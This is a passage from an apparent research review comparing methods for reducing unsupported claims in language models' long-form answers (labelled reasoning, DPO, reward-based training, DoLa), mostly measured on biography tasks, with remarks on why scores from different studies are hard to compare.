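| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 39.9 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 43.5 | 47.7 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.2 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 61.1 |

Labelled reasoning scored highest with every model, 5 to 10 points above the better of the two reward methods. The Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter than before, so the higher scores did not come from writing more.

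Luo and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and their versions look weak. In the original experiment, the all-or-nothing reward cut the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's unsupported claims by about three-quarters, but in the rerun it barely changed the same model's score. The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain this, because the claim counts that Chen, Asai and colleagues published correspond to a rise in F1 from about 31 to 43, with a target of 26 supported claims. The training requests, settings or verifier may have made the difference. Luo and colleagues probably also tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals, as is usual when researchers test a new method against older ones.

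When Luo and colleagues kept the revised answers but removed the reliability labels, the biography score fell to 48.1 for the largest Qwen model and 55.7 for Llama, almost the same as the better reward method's score for each model. Ordinary supervised training on filtered answers therefore worked about as well as reinforcement learning here, which suggests that the method's advantage came from the labels.

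### Which gains can be compared, and do they add up?

Scores from different studies are a poor guide to which method is best. Before any further training, 31.6% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's biographical claims were supported in Newman and colleagues' test, 38.6% in Xie and colleagues' and 74.8% in Tian and colleagues'. Tian and colleagues asked for short biographies of well-known people, which probably explains much of the difference. Percentage reductions also vary between studies. DPO with Tian and colleagues' rankings cut this model's share of unsupported claims by 33% in their own test, but by only 13% in Xie and colleagues' rerun.

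Comparisons within a study are safer, and three of them found that rankings or rewards beat supervised fine-tuning on biographies. With the same verifier, DPO led by 4.6 points in Xie and colleagues' test of Llama 3. It led by 10 points in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' study and by about 6 to 8 in Chen, Asai and colleagues', where online training led by up to 32. But in all three, the supervised model learned to imitate its own most accurate whole answers, including their errors. If three-quarters of a model's claims are usually wrong, the best of eight biographies can still be mostly wrong. Newman and colleagues removed doubtful claims one by one, but none of these studies tested that method against DPO or online rewards. The closest comparison is Luo and colleagues' version without labels, which roughly tied with the reward methods.

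The evidence is also thinner outside biographies. Of the groups cited here, only Tian and colleagues report separate results for medical questions, and only Kang and colleagues report results for plots.

Gains from different stages add up only partly. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gained about 11 points on biographies from supervised fine-tuning and another 10 or 11 from the next stage. But developers' own post-training seems to leave less room for improvement. Li and colleagues raised FActScore by 14.4 points when they started from a base model, but by only 3.9, from 61.1% to 65.0%, with the chat version. Tian and colleagues also added DoLa, which chooses words by comparing the predictions of different layers of the model, to their DPO-trained models. On biographies, it raised Llama 1's accuracy from 81% to 86% but lowered Llama 2's from 90% to 87%.

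If a model already writes short, cautious biographies, as the fine-tuned Mistral does, rewarding accuracy alone would probably make them even shorter. Rewarding coverage might recover some of the lost detail. In Li and colleagues' test of the chat version, the number of supported claims in answers to LongFact questions rose from 41% to 69% of a 64-claim target, and the share of claims that were supported rose slightly, from 78.8% to 80.8%.
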